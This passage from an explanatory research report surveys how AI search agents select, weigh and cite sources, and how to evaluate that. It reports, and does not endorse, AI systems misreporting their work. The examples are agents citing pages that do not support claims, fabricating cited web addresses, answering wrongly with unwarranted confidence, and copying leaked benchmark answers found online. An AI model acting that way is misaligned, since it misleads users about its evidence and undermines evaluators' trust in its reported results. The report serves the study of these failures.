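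It is often sensible for an agent to build on its earlier queries, but doing so brings back many of the same pages. *ITER* (2026) examined 26,482 research sessions in which every search returned ten documents. An average of 7.6 were new on the second search, and 3.9 from the eighth onward. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) likewise found that on three AI search engines, two answers to the same prompt shared more sources when the queries behind them were more alike.

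The order of the first results also matters. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on questions about invented people and events. The first search returned one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Putting the document that supported the wrong answer first made nine of the models adopt that answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full without searching, its order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

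Some agents gave wrong answers because they didn't look further. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in 43% of the trials in which it didn't open the right document, and in none of the 58 in which it did. MiniMax M2.5, however, adopted the wrong answer 66% of the time even after opening the right document. The agents had only three tool calls for searching and reading, so these rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

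Having already worked on a false lead can keep an agent from abandoning it. Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten earlier steps and checked whether they then switched to a more productive line of search. Qwen3-Next switched 87% of the time after ten neutral steps, but only 23.5% of the time after ten steps toward a dead end. Seven other models were also less likely to switch after the dead-end steps, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points.

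An agent can also stop searching too soon. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a test in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before gathering enough evidence in 76.5% of their attempts. In *DRNOISE* (2026), each of 100 tasks has two indirect routes to the right answer and one plausible document that directly states a wrong one. That document greatly reduced accuracy on tasks that strong agents can otherwise solve.

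Telling agents more about when to stop doesn't necessarily help. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested questions whose source failed three times and then started working. When researchers told a small model, Qwen3-8B, that it could answer without evidence, it answered 55% of these questions before seeing any real results.

### The wording of a question

A slant can begin before the first search, with the words the user chooses. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 experiments on this with 9,906 people. On six assigned topics, including caffeine and nuclear energy, participants' beliefs weakly predicted the direction of their search terms (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24). When people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of that group said they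 had chosen their terms to confirm their beliefs.

Leung and Urminsky assigned search terms at random to test whether the terms themselves change beliefs. People who searched Google for "nuclear energy is good" ended up with more favorable views than people who searched for "nuclear energy is bad". In another experiment, 52% of students who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

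Searching again didn't weaken the link between people's earlier and later beliefs. Asking them beforehand to imagine the opposite search reduced but didn't remove the effect of their wording. Showing them broader results worked better, and they found these just as relevant and useful as results for their own terms. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains that people seldom correct the problem themselves because they don't notice that their queries are biased, so they treat skewed results as representative.

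On some platforms, the wording of a query can greatly affect how much misinformation it returns. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) audited TikTok searches about breast cancer. The query "natural ways to reduce breast lump" returned 94 relevant videos, and the researchers labeled 87 of them as possible misinformation. Wording about alternative medicine multiplied the odds of that label by almost 18 compared with medical wording.

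A user's wrong guess can slant an agent's searches. Xiao and Yu gave some questions an extra sentence in which the user named a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. This lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 percentage points and its chance of finding any document supporting the right answer by 55.5 points. Luna often included the suggested name in its queries, and the search tool matched keywords, so it returned pages about that person.

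Two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5, opened documents supporting the right answer about as often with the user's suggestion as without it, but their accuracy fell by 15 and 21 points, respectively. The suggestion had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

The same pattern appears on health questions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that answers agreed with the established facts most often when the question's wording was consistent with them, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it contradicted them. This order held for every model and dataset in the study.

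But slanted evidence doesn't always produce a slanted answer. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) studied a fact-checking system that writes an imaginary article about a claim and then searches for similar text. They had it write one article supporting each claim and another refuting it. Of all the documents the two searches found, only 42% appeared in both, yet the system's verdicts stayed fairly stable. The system searched a collection drawn from fact-checking sites, so even a one-sided search may have found reliable evidence, which an agent on the open web can't count on.

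### Making agents look for counter-evidence

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to search for evidence against its leading answer before replying. Xiao and Yu tested this on agents that had received a wrong suggestion. Qwen3-Next opened documents supporting the right answer 22.5 points more often, and its accuracy rose by 23 points. GLM-5 opened them hardly any more often, yet its accuracy rose by 30 points, so the instruction may have changed how it weighed what it read. MiniMax M2.5 opened them 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate, so a model must also be able to judge the counter-evidence it finds.

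A more elaborate approach is to explore several possible answers before settling on one. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest mistake from which each failed search couldn't recover. About 78% of failures on BrowseComp, a test with hard-to-find answers, began while the agent was still choosing a direction, compared with about 6% on GAIA, a broader test of AI assistants.

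In successful searches on BrowseComp, agents tended to investigate specific candidates and move between them. Zhou and colleagues measured this movement as changes of direction per query. Agents succeeded only 25% of the time when they focused on specific candidates but seldom changed direction, and 26% of the time when they changed direction often without specific candidates.

When several directions look plausible, a model in the HypoSearch system proposes up to five hypotheses, such as five people who might fit the clues. A separate search starts from each one without access to the others' findings, so an early favorite can't keep the rest from being explored. Each search produces a report on the evidence for and against its hypothesis and what remains uncertain. Another model compares the reports, then either answers or proposes better hypotheses for another round.

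On a small version of BrowseComp, HypoSearch raised Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy from 46.7% to 60.0%. But running five ordinary searches and keeping the most confident answer raised it to 58.3%, so most of the gain could have come from searching more than once. HypoSearch's clearer advantage is that it uses fewer tool calls. With another model, Kimi-K25, it used about 133 per question, compared with about 205 for five full searches.

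*FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses separate agents to look for counter-evidence. A "Searcher" proposes an answer, and "Falsifiers" that don't share its working notes try to refute it. In one example, the Searcher thought a question described the Chinese company Alibaba. A Falsifier found that Alibaba didn't match the question on the year it listed its shares or on its finance chief's background and appointment date. The Searcher dropped Alibaba and found the right company, VNET.

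Adding Falsifiers to a small model raised its average score on five benchmarks from 51.8 to 55.5. More than half of that gain came from one benchmark, which tests collecting many separate facts, and the score on GAIA fell. Training the model to use the Falsifiers' reports raised the average to 64.7, while a version trained without Falsifiers averaged 52.8. The agents apparently needed training to benefit much from criticism.

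### Estimating what the unread documents say

These methods try to make the search fairer. Xiao and colleagues instead estimate how far a finished search has strayed from the evidence available to it. They fix a candidate pool of N documents in advance and give each one a score, Y, from −1 to +1 for the direction and strength of its evidence. The candidate-pool target is the average over the whole pool:

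target = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ) / N, where n = N

The Opened Mean is the average over only the documents the agent read.

Suppose a pool has ten documents, six that support a claim (+1) and four that oppose it (−1). The target is (6 − 4)/10 = +0.2. An agent reads one document, choosing each supporting document with probability 0.15 and each opposing one with probability 0.025. It therefore has a 90% chance of reading a supporting document, and its Opened Mean averages 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, which makes the pool's weak support for the claim look strong.

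If the system has recorded these probabilities, it can give more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to choose by multiplying the score of the document read by 1/(10p), where p is the probability of choosing it. A supporting document then gives +0.67 and an opposing one gives −4. The average is 0.9 × 0.67 − 0.1 × 4 = +0.2, which is correct. But no single search gives +0.2, and −4 is far outside the possible range.

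To reduce this variation, Xiao and colleagues developed Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS). Before the search, a model predicts a score, m, for every document in the pool. The documents the agent reads are then used only to correct errors in those predictions:

corrected estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × Σ (Y − m) / (N × p × s)

Here m̄ is the average prediction for the whole pool, K is the maximum number of search rounds, s is the probability that the search reaches a given round, and the sum covers the documents read. If the agent had a 50% chance of reaching a round, the document from that round counts double, to make up for the searches that would have stopped earlier.

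CESS then moves the result part of the way back toward the prediction, which statisticians call shrinkage:

CESS = m̄ + λ × (corrected estimate − m̄)

At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the prediction, and at λ = 1, it includes the full correction. The method also keeps the final estimate between −1 and +1.

In the ten-document example, suppose the model predicts +0.5 for each supporting document and −0.5 for each opposing one, so m̄ is +0.1. With λ at 0.5, the possible results are:

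| Estimate | If the agent reads support (90%) | If it reads opposition (10%) | Average estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened Mean | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.80 | 0.84 |
| Weighted by 1/(10p) | +0.67 | −4.00 | +0.20 | 0.84 |
| Prediction plus full correction | +0.43 | −1.90 | +0.20 | 0.42 |
| CESS | +0.27 | −0.90 | +0.15 | 0.17 |

Weighting removes the bias, but the estimates are still, on average, as far from the target as the Opened Mean. Shrinkage brings back a little bias but greatly reduces the error. The prediction alone would have been off by only 0.10, so correcting it isn't worthwhile when the predictions are this good.

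### How well the correction works

Xiao and colleagues tested CESS on 200 questions from medical systematic reviews, with four search rounds each, and on the public research agent. Sensitivity to document order is how much an estimate changes when the same pool is ranked with supporting documents first instead of opposing ones. Lower figures are better:

| Method | Medical reviews: error | Medical reviews: sensitivity to order | Public agent: error | Public agent: sensitivity to order |
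|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened Mean | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Prediction alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Prediction plus full correction | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

On the medical reviews, CESS had 9.2% less error than the Opened Mean and was 39.4% less sensitive to document order. For the public agent, whose estimates used only the first two documents it selected, CESS reduced error by 60.1% and sensitivity to document order by 87.2%.

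Most of the reduction in the public agent's error came from the prediction, which cut the error by 58% without using anything the agent read. On the medical reviews, the full correction did worse than the Opened Mean until the researchers applied shrinkage.

A simpler method was also more accurate than CESS in a test with up to ten search rounds. It moved the Opened Mean three-quarters of the way toward the average target from other questions. Its error was 0.243, compared with 0.310 for CESS. CESS was less sensitive to document order (0.161 compared with 0.239).

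The researchers also compared CESS with simple shrinkage in 28 settings. When the two had equal error, CESS was less sensitive to order in 10 settings and never detectably more sensitive. When they were equally sensitive, CESS had more error in 10 settings and less in 3. CESS is better than trusting the documents an agent happened to read, but not clearly better than simpler ways of shrinking the estimate.

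### Why the correction can't measure a search policy's effect

A search policy is an agent's way of choosing documents and deciding when to stop. Comparing corrected estimates can't show a developer how much a policy slants what the agent reads, because correction removes the slant from the estimates. Suppose a second agent chooses each of the ten documents with probability 0.1. Its Opened Mean averages +0.2, compared with +0.8 for the first agent, so the difference in policy shifts the average of the evidence they read by 0.6. After full correction, both agents' estimates average +0.2.

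Xiao and colleagues prove that this holds for any estimate whose average equals the pool target under every policy. Such an estimate removes the policy's influence, so it can't measure that influence. To measure it, a developer has to run both policies and compare what the agent reads under each.

The researchers did this in 4,800 searches, combining two ways of choosing documents (the agent's own and uniform random choice) with two ways of stopping (the agent's own decision and a fixed ten rounds). The difference between two CESS estimates correlated at only 0.24 to 0.27 with the directly measured effect of how the agent chose documents. The effects of document choice were moderately consistent across three repeated runs, but the effects of stopping were not, so a single run is weak evidence of how stopping slanted a particular answer.

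### What the estimate can't tell an auditor

CESS requires a known pool of documents and a record of the probability of choosing each one. Xiao and colleagues had both because they supplied the documents and controlled how the system selected them. Someone auditing a commercial agent on the open web usually has neither.

If the agent could never have chosen some documents, CESS gives a range instead of a single estimate. Suppose it could never have chosen two of the four opposing documents. The other eight documents have an average score of +0.5, and the two missing scores could be anything from −1 to +1, so the target, the average over all ten, lies between +0.2 and +0.6.

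The target can also differ from the truth. In the medical tests, a document's score reflected whether a study reported an increase or a decrease in an outcome, not how large the change was or whether patients benefited. Every document had equal weight, although the method allows an auditor to give less weight to copies or poor studies. Suppose a pool contained the Swedish acetaminophen study, scored −1 for its sibling comparison, and five news reports that gave only the raw autism rates, scored +1 each. The target would be +0.67, so even a perfect estimate of it would point to the wrong answer.

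## How can an agent's source selection be evaluated?

An outside auditor usually sees only an agent's answer and its links, not the pages it passed over. Most evaluations therefore check whether the links support the answer, whether the linked pages are good, or whether the agent can find a particular page. An agent can do well on one of these tests and badly on the others.

### Citation support

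Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of citation support. Citation recall shows how much of an answer a reader can check, and citation precision shows how many of the links are any use:

citation recall = fully supported statements / statements about the world

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

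A citation that supports only part of a statement still counts toward precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and none of them does so alone. For example, an agent might write four sentences about Tylenol in pregnancy:

| Sentence | Pages cited | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A study of nearly 2.5 million Swedish children found no link with autism among siblings. | One gives the number of children, the other the sibling result | Yes | 2 of 2 |
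| Untreated fever can endanger mother and child. | A medical society's page that says so, and a page on doses for toddlers | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| The FDA has banned the drug in pregnancy. | An FDA page about a label change | No | 0 of 1 |
| Some studies find that about half of pregnant women take the drug. | None | No | None |

Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. The last sentence is true but lowers recall because the reader can't check it. A false sentence would count as supported if the cited page made the same mistake. An answer that gave the Swedish study's raw autism rates but not its sibling comparison could score 100% on both measures.

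When Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check four AI search engines in early 2023, average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. Recent results vary widely, even for the same product. Xu and colleagues split Google's AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that 11.0% lacked support. No cited page mentioned the point for 7.0% of claims, a cited page contradicted the claim for 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other for 1.4%. The team couldn't read social media and video pages. If those pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

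Agnoli, Barna and colleagues got a much worse result in *Does the Citation Matter?* (September 2026). They put 3,611 questions to Google, taken from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of health conversations with physician-written grading criteria. They estimated that cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements they could check. They suggest that their questions were harder and note that they used a different checking model. The health topic alone can't explain the gap, because only about 5% of Xu's health claims lacked support. Agnoli's team also seems to have used a stricter test, checking each statement against only the pages attached to it, whereas Xu's team compared each claim with every page the Overview cited.

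The 56.7% is itself a correction. The checking model had accepted 47.1% of the statements, but it was stricter than people. In a sample of 100 statements, people judged 67 to be supported, and the model accepted 51 of those (76.1%). It also accepted 3 of the 33 that people rejected (9.1%). The standard correction for this kind of error gives the published figure:

true share = (accepted share − wrongly accepted share) / (rightly accepted share − wrongly accepted share)

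(0.471 − 0.091) / (0.761 − 0.091) = 0.567

Because the correction relies on only 100 statements, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 69%.

Deep research agents also often cite pages that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models. For the 11 leading closed models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them. The researchers call this last measure factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited page supports the claim, not whether the claim is true.

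Citation support got worse when agents were allowed to search more. As Onweller's team raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the supported share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload. Their scoring may also have contributed, because they checked each claim against each of its citations separately. A sentence that combines facts from two pages, like the first one in the table above, would fail twice because neither page supports all of it, and an agent that reads more pages may write more such sentences.

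Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were fabricated. Leaving these citations out of an audit inflates the rate of support. If an agent gives 100 citations, ten of them to invented pages, and 63 of the other 90 support their statements, an auditor who leaves out the pages that won't open will report 70% support when the real figure is 63%.

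The most important limitation is that citation support may have little to do with accuracy. In Agnoli's data, the share of supported statements had a correlation of 0.01 with scores on the physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness. Overviews with no citations earned 40.4% of the available points, and those with citations earned 39.2%. On shorter questions, the correlation was still weak, at 0.06. Gemini may have written many of the answers from memory and found citations afterward, or the web pages may have been out of date. Another reason is that the Overviews lost most of their accuracy points for omissions, which can't be detected by checking the statements they did make.

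### The quality of the cited pages

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, rated the pages themselves. They gave 100 questions, from product searches to debates, to eight language models, three AI search tools and Google. They then scored the 3,996 pages that these systems cited or returned, from 1 to 5 on each of eight metrics:

| Metric | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Content relevance | The page fully answers the question |
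| Factual accuracy | Its claims are verifiable and it cites primary sources |
| Objectivity | It is neutral and doesn't push one agenda |
| Freshness | It is recent enough for the question |
| Ownership accountability | Its owner and funding are clear |
| Author accountability | It names an author with credentials a reader can check |
| Domain authority | The site has a long-standing reputation |
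| Layout clarity | It is easy to read, without intrusive ads |

The overall score is out of 100, and each of the first three metrics counts 1.5 times as much as each of the others. GPT-5 came first with 89.1, followed by Grok-4.1-Fast with 83.4 and an AI search tool called Gensee with 81.8. Google's top five results came seventh with 79.9, and another search tool, Tavily, came last with 78.3. GPT-5's sources ranked first on six of the eight metrics but were slightly less relevant than Google's.

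GPT-5's lead is fairly large, but the ten systems from third place down are within four points of one another. A language model did the scoring, and on 45 pages that two graduate students also graded, its scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.37 to 0.91 points, depending on the metric. Jin's team had used the same 45 pages to develop the model's instructions, so the model could be less accurate on new pages. One of the researchers is also affiliated with the company that makes Gensee.

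Good sources didn't guarantee a good account of a dispute. On a set of debate questions, GPT-5 scored 0.38 for acknowledging that people disagree, while Gemini 3 Flash, whose sources ranked ninth overall, scored 0.72.

Jin and colleagues also tried to separate the model's contribution from the search tool's. They connected two DeepSeek models, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't, to both Gensee and Tavily:

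| Model | Source quality with Tavily | Source quality with Gensee |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 70.1 | 76.0 |
| With reasoning | 75.8 | 74.1 |

The better search tool helped the simpler model but not the reasoning model. The researchers concluded that good search can replace reasoning and even outperform it. The claim that it can outperform reasoning depends on a difference of 0.2 points, and recalculating the totals from the eight published averages puts the reasoning model with Tavily slightly ahead. The design is still useful because it varies the model and the search tool separately.

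SourceBench scores each page separately, so five careful rewrites of one news agency report could all get high marks. Its accuracy metric also rewards visible references, which a page can have without being right. Agnoli's team found that such signs were poor guides to the accuracy of health answers. Scores on one health-website checklist, which covers named authors, references, dates and disclosed interests, had a correlation of −0.05 with the answers' accuracy and completeness. The correlation was 0.10 for another, which looks for a qualified author or institution and a statement that the page doesn't replace a doctor.

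### The right kind of source for the question

A personal blog may be a good source for a recipe but a bad one for a drug dose, so *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) scored sources by both subject and type of publication. The team collected 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities covering subjects such as medicine, law and programming. Ten models from five companies answered all of them, producing 761,495 citations the team could evaluate.

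Each citation received three scores from 1 to 5. The first, for suitability, came from a matrix of ten subjects and six types of source, such as official institutions, research papers and blogs. A panel of ten specialists for each subject checked the matrix. The second score came from a matrix that compared the user's intent with the page's purpose, so a promotional page would score badly on a factual question. The third measured whether the sentence containing the citation reflected the page's content. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure.

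By this standard, 27.1% of citations were to an unsuitable type of source, 30.6% misrepresented the page, and 5.1% were to pages whose purpose didn't fit the question. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time and misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time. For Claude Haiku, the rates were 30.1% and 12.3%.

Seo and colleagues call this a trade-off between choosing suitable sources and reporting them faithfully. But models from the same company had similar results, so the evidence is closer to five independent cases than ten. The trade-off also doesn't hold for individual citations. If the three kinds of failure were unrelated, about 0.42% of citations (0.051 × 0.306 × 0.271) would fail in all three ways, which matches the observed share. An auditor who measured only one kind would therefore miss most of the citations that failed in some other way.

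Differences between companies accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability and 88% of the variation in faithfulness. Seo's team attributes this mostly to the companies' search systems, though models from one company also share much of their training. A comparison of two Perplexity models supports the team's explanation. The reasoning model misrepresented its sources 18.0% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the version without reasoning, but their shares of unsuitable sources differed by less than two percentage points.

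The team could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited addresses. Forums often blocked its crawler, so the real share of unsuitable sources may be higher. The matrix also treats every page of one type alike, so on a medical question it would mark down a blog by a leading specialist.

An auditor should check an agent's citations as well as its answer. On one question, about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately, while Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations misrepresented the page.

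### Finding and crediting news stories

Source selection is simpler to test with news, because an auditor can choose an article in advance and check whether the agent finds it. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University took ten articles from each of 20 publishers. It gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the first three results.

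The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the AI search tools it tested answered more than 60% of queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt only 15 times. Some tools cited republished copies instead of the originals. Perplexity Pro did this for three of the ten *Texas Tribune* articles, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the *Tribune*.

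This test has clear right answers and measures confidence as well as accuracy. But few people use an AI assistant to identify an excerpt, and finding a named source is different from deciding which source to trust.

Broadcasters have since run a more realistic test. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news in 14 languages. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union [EBU], 2025) reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31% of answers, while 20% had major errors of fact. Gemini raised the average, as the EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers and in less than 25% of those from each other assistant.

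These figures may already have been improving. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported that significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in the new one. The new study's overall figure is 45%, so the 37% presumably covers only the part comparable with the BBC's. Both the Tow Center and the broadcasters tested models that companies have since replaced, so their methods are now more useful than their rankings.

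### What can distort the scores

Ratings of whole domains cover mostly news sites, and a result can reverse depending on which links are compared. Xu and colleagues found that the sources in AI Overviews were more credible on average than all the links on Google's first page. But Google's first link alone scored higher than the Overviews, at 0.777 compared with 0.740 on their scale. When they compared the Overviews with the first ten links, the Overviews scored higher, at 0.730 compared with 0.696. The Overviews also scored higher than the full first page on two of three other sets of ratings, and the third showed no significant difference.

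Model judges may share the biases that an auditor wants to measure. Language models respond strongly to publishers' names, so a judge that sees those names may reward an agent for having the same preferences. Checking the judge against human ratings doesn't rule this out, because people know the famous names too. To test for this, an auditor could have the judge score the same page twice, once with the real publisher's name and once with another.

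A judge can also suit one system better than others. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) compared four companies' research agents and found that cited sources fully supported 55% to 71% of claims. They had adjusted their judge's instructions until its scores matched experts' scores on 120 reports, all written by Qwen's agent. Qwen then came first on overall quality and on average support. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Qwen may have deserved first place, but adjusting the judge on reports from all four systems would have been fairer.

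User votes aren't a good replacement for judges. Search Arena collects votes from people who compare two AI systems' answers with citations. According to Seo's team, research on Search Arena and a separate study of trust found that more citations make an answer seem more credible, whether or not the citations support it. A company could therefore improve its ratings by adding irrelevant links. In the earlier analysis of a comparison website, voters also showed no significant preference for better news sources.

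Agents can sometimes find a test's answers online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this with medical exam questions, which often appear on study sites and forums. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions. In another agent, Tongyi Deep Research, the researchers looked at 39 search steps that exposed an answer to one of the tests. The agent's current answer was right 8% of the time just before these steps and 90% just after. (They counted having no answer yet as wrong, which exaggerates the change.)

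The effect on total scores was smaller, at up to 4%. Gemini was already right on 97% of the questions without web search, so the leaks can't have added much to its 99% with search. But even a small effect is a problem when evaluating source selection, because an agent that copied an answer key would get the same credit as one that found and weighed the medical evidence. Limiting which sites an agent can search doesn't necessarily prevent leaks. An agent called Valyu found no leaked answers to the exam questions, apparently because it searched curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research, but its leakage rate was 78% on a test made from PubMed articles.

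An agent can give different answers when asked the same question twice. The Tow Center ran each query once and warned that a second run would probably produce different results. A small difference between two agents may therefore be due to chance, especially if the auditor used few questions.

### A protocol for testing source selection

A better evaluation would change one thing at a time. Researchers have tried most of the methods this would need, but they haven't combined them in the studies described here.

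The tester should first log every stage, including the queries, results, opened pages, notes and citations. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) showed how such logs can locate a mistake. The study compared each model's output with its input in three open research systems where several models pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the model that coordinates the work and writes the report. About 31% of these errors were claims that its notes didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes.

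Hirsch's team also used the logs to devise a remedy. When they told the coordinating model not to use uncited information, and gave it extracts from the sources instead of other models' summaries, citation recall rose by 5 percentage points. The log analysis is inexact, since its labels matched people's on only 76% of 50 sentences. It also assumes the sources are correct, so it can find where a fact got lost or distorted but not whether the agent chose the right page.

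Next, the tester needs a fixed pool of documents for each question. Suppose there are 60 questions, of which 20 have settled answers, 20 divide experts and 20 are about values. For each document, the tester records the publisher, the stance, the quality of the evidence and where that evidence came from. The agent can then search this closed collection, or the tester can hand it a fixed selection. The table shows what to vary and which parts researchers have tried:

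| Step | What it tests | Tried by | Not tried in the studies described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log every stage | Where the agent lost or distorted evidence | Hirsch and colleagues, on open systems | Complete logs from commercial agents |
| Hold the pool fixed | Whether agents choose differently from the same documents | Brouillette and colleagues, on factual questions; Xiao and colleagues, on medical reviews | One pool design for all three kinds of contested question |
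| Swap source labels | How much the publisher's name matters | Schuster, Khan, Dai, Song and their colleagues | Whether swapping real publishers' names makes answers on contested questions less accurate |
| Add copies | Whether repetition counts as evidence | Schuster's team and the *EchoSpec* researchers | Whether copies raise confidence when the answer stays the same |
| Vary the share of each stance | Whether the answer follows the number of pages | Yang and colleagues, on questions without an accepted answer | The same test on settled questions |
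| Score accuracy and confidence separately | Whether the agent knows when it may be wrong | *When Evidence Conflicts*, on health questions | Separate results for each kind of contested question |

Adding copies shouldn't change a good agent's answer or confidence. Swapping labels may reasonably change the answer, but a famous name shouldn't make the agent accept a weak study over a much stronger one.

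On a settled question, raising the share of opposing pages from 10% to 50% shouldn't change the agent's verdict if the good studies are still in the selection. On a question about values, the agent shouldn't give a position less consideration because fewer pages support it.

To score confidence, the tester can ask the agent for the probability that its answer is right and calculate the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts:

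Brier score = average of (stated probability − result)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between an agent's stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose two agents are each right on 70% of the settled questions. If one always says it is 70% sure, its score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If the other always says it is 95% sure, its score is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² ≈ 0.27. They are equally accurate, but the second misleads its users about how far to trust its answers.

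The Brier score can't grade the answer to an entire expert dispute or value dispute, because there may be no agreed answer to compare it with. For expert disputes, specialists could write grading criteria in advance, as physicians did for HealthBench. For value disputes, the tester could check the factual claims and the coverage of each position, without rewarding a particular verdict. Averaging the scores for all three kinds of question would hide the problem with an agent that handles value disputes well because it treats every question as a value dispute.

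The tester should run every combination of changes several times. With two sets of labels, copies either present or absent, and three shares of opposing pages, each question has 12 versions. Five runs of each version for 60 questions come to 3,600 runs per agent. The tester can then compare versions of the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions don't affect the result.

Two further runs would help explain the results. In the first, the agent answers without any documents, which shows what it already knows. Agnoli's team had no such comparison, so they couldn't tell whether Gemini relied on its sources or its memory. In the second, the agent answers the same questions using the live web, and the tester checks the logs for leaked answers. If the agent does well with the fixed pool but badly on the live web, the likely causes are its queries, the search engine or the quality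 of what is online, and the logs should help the tester identify which.
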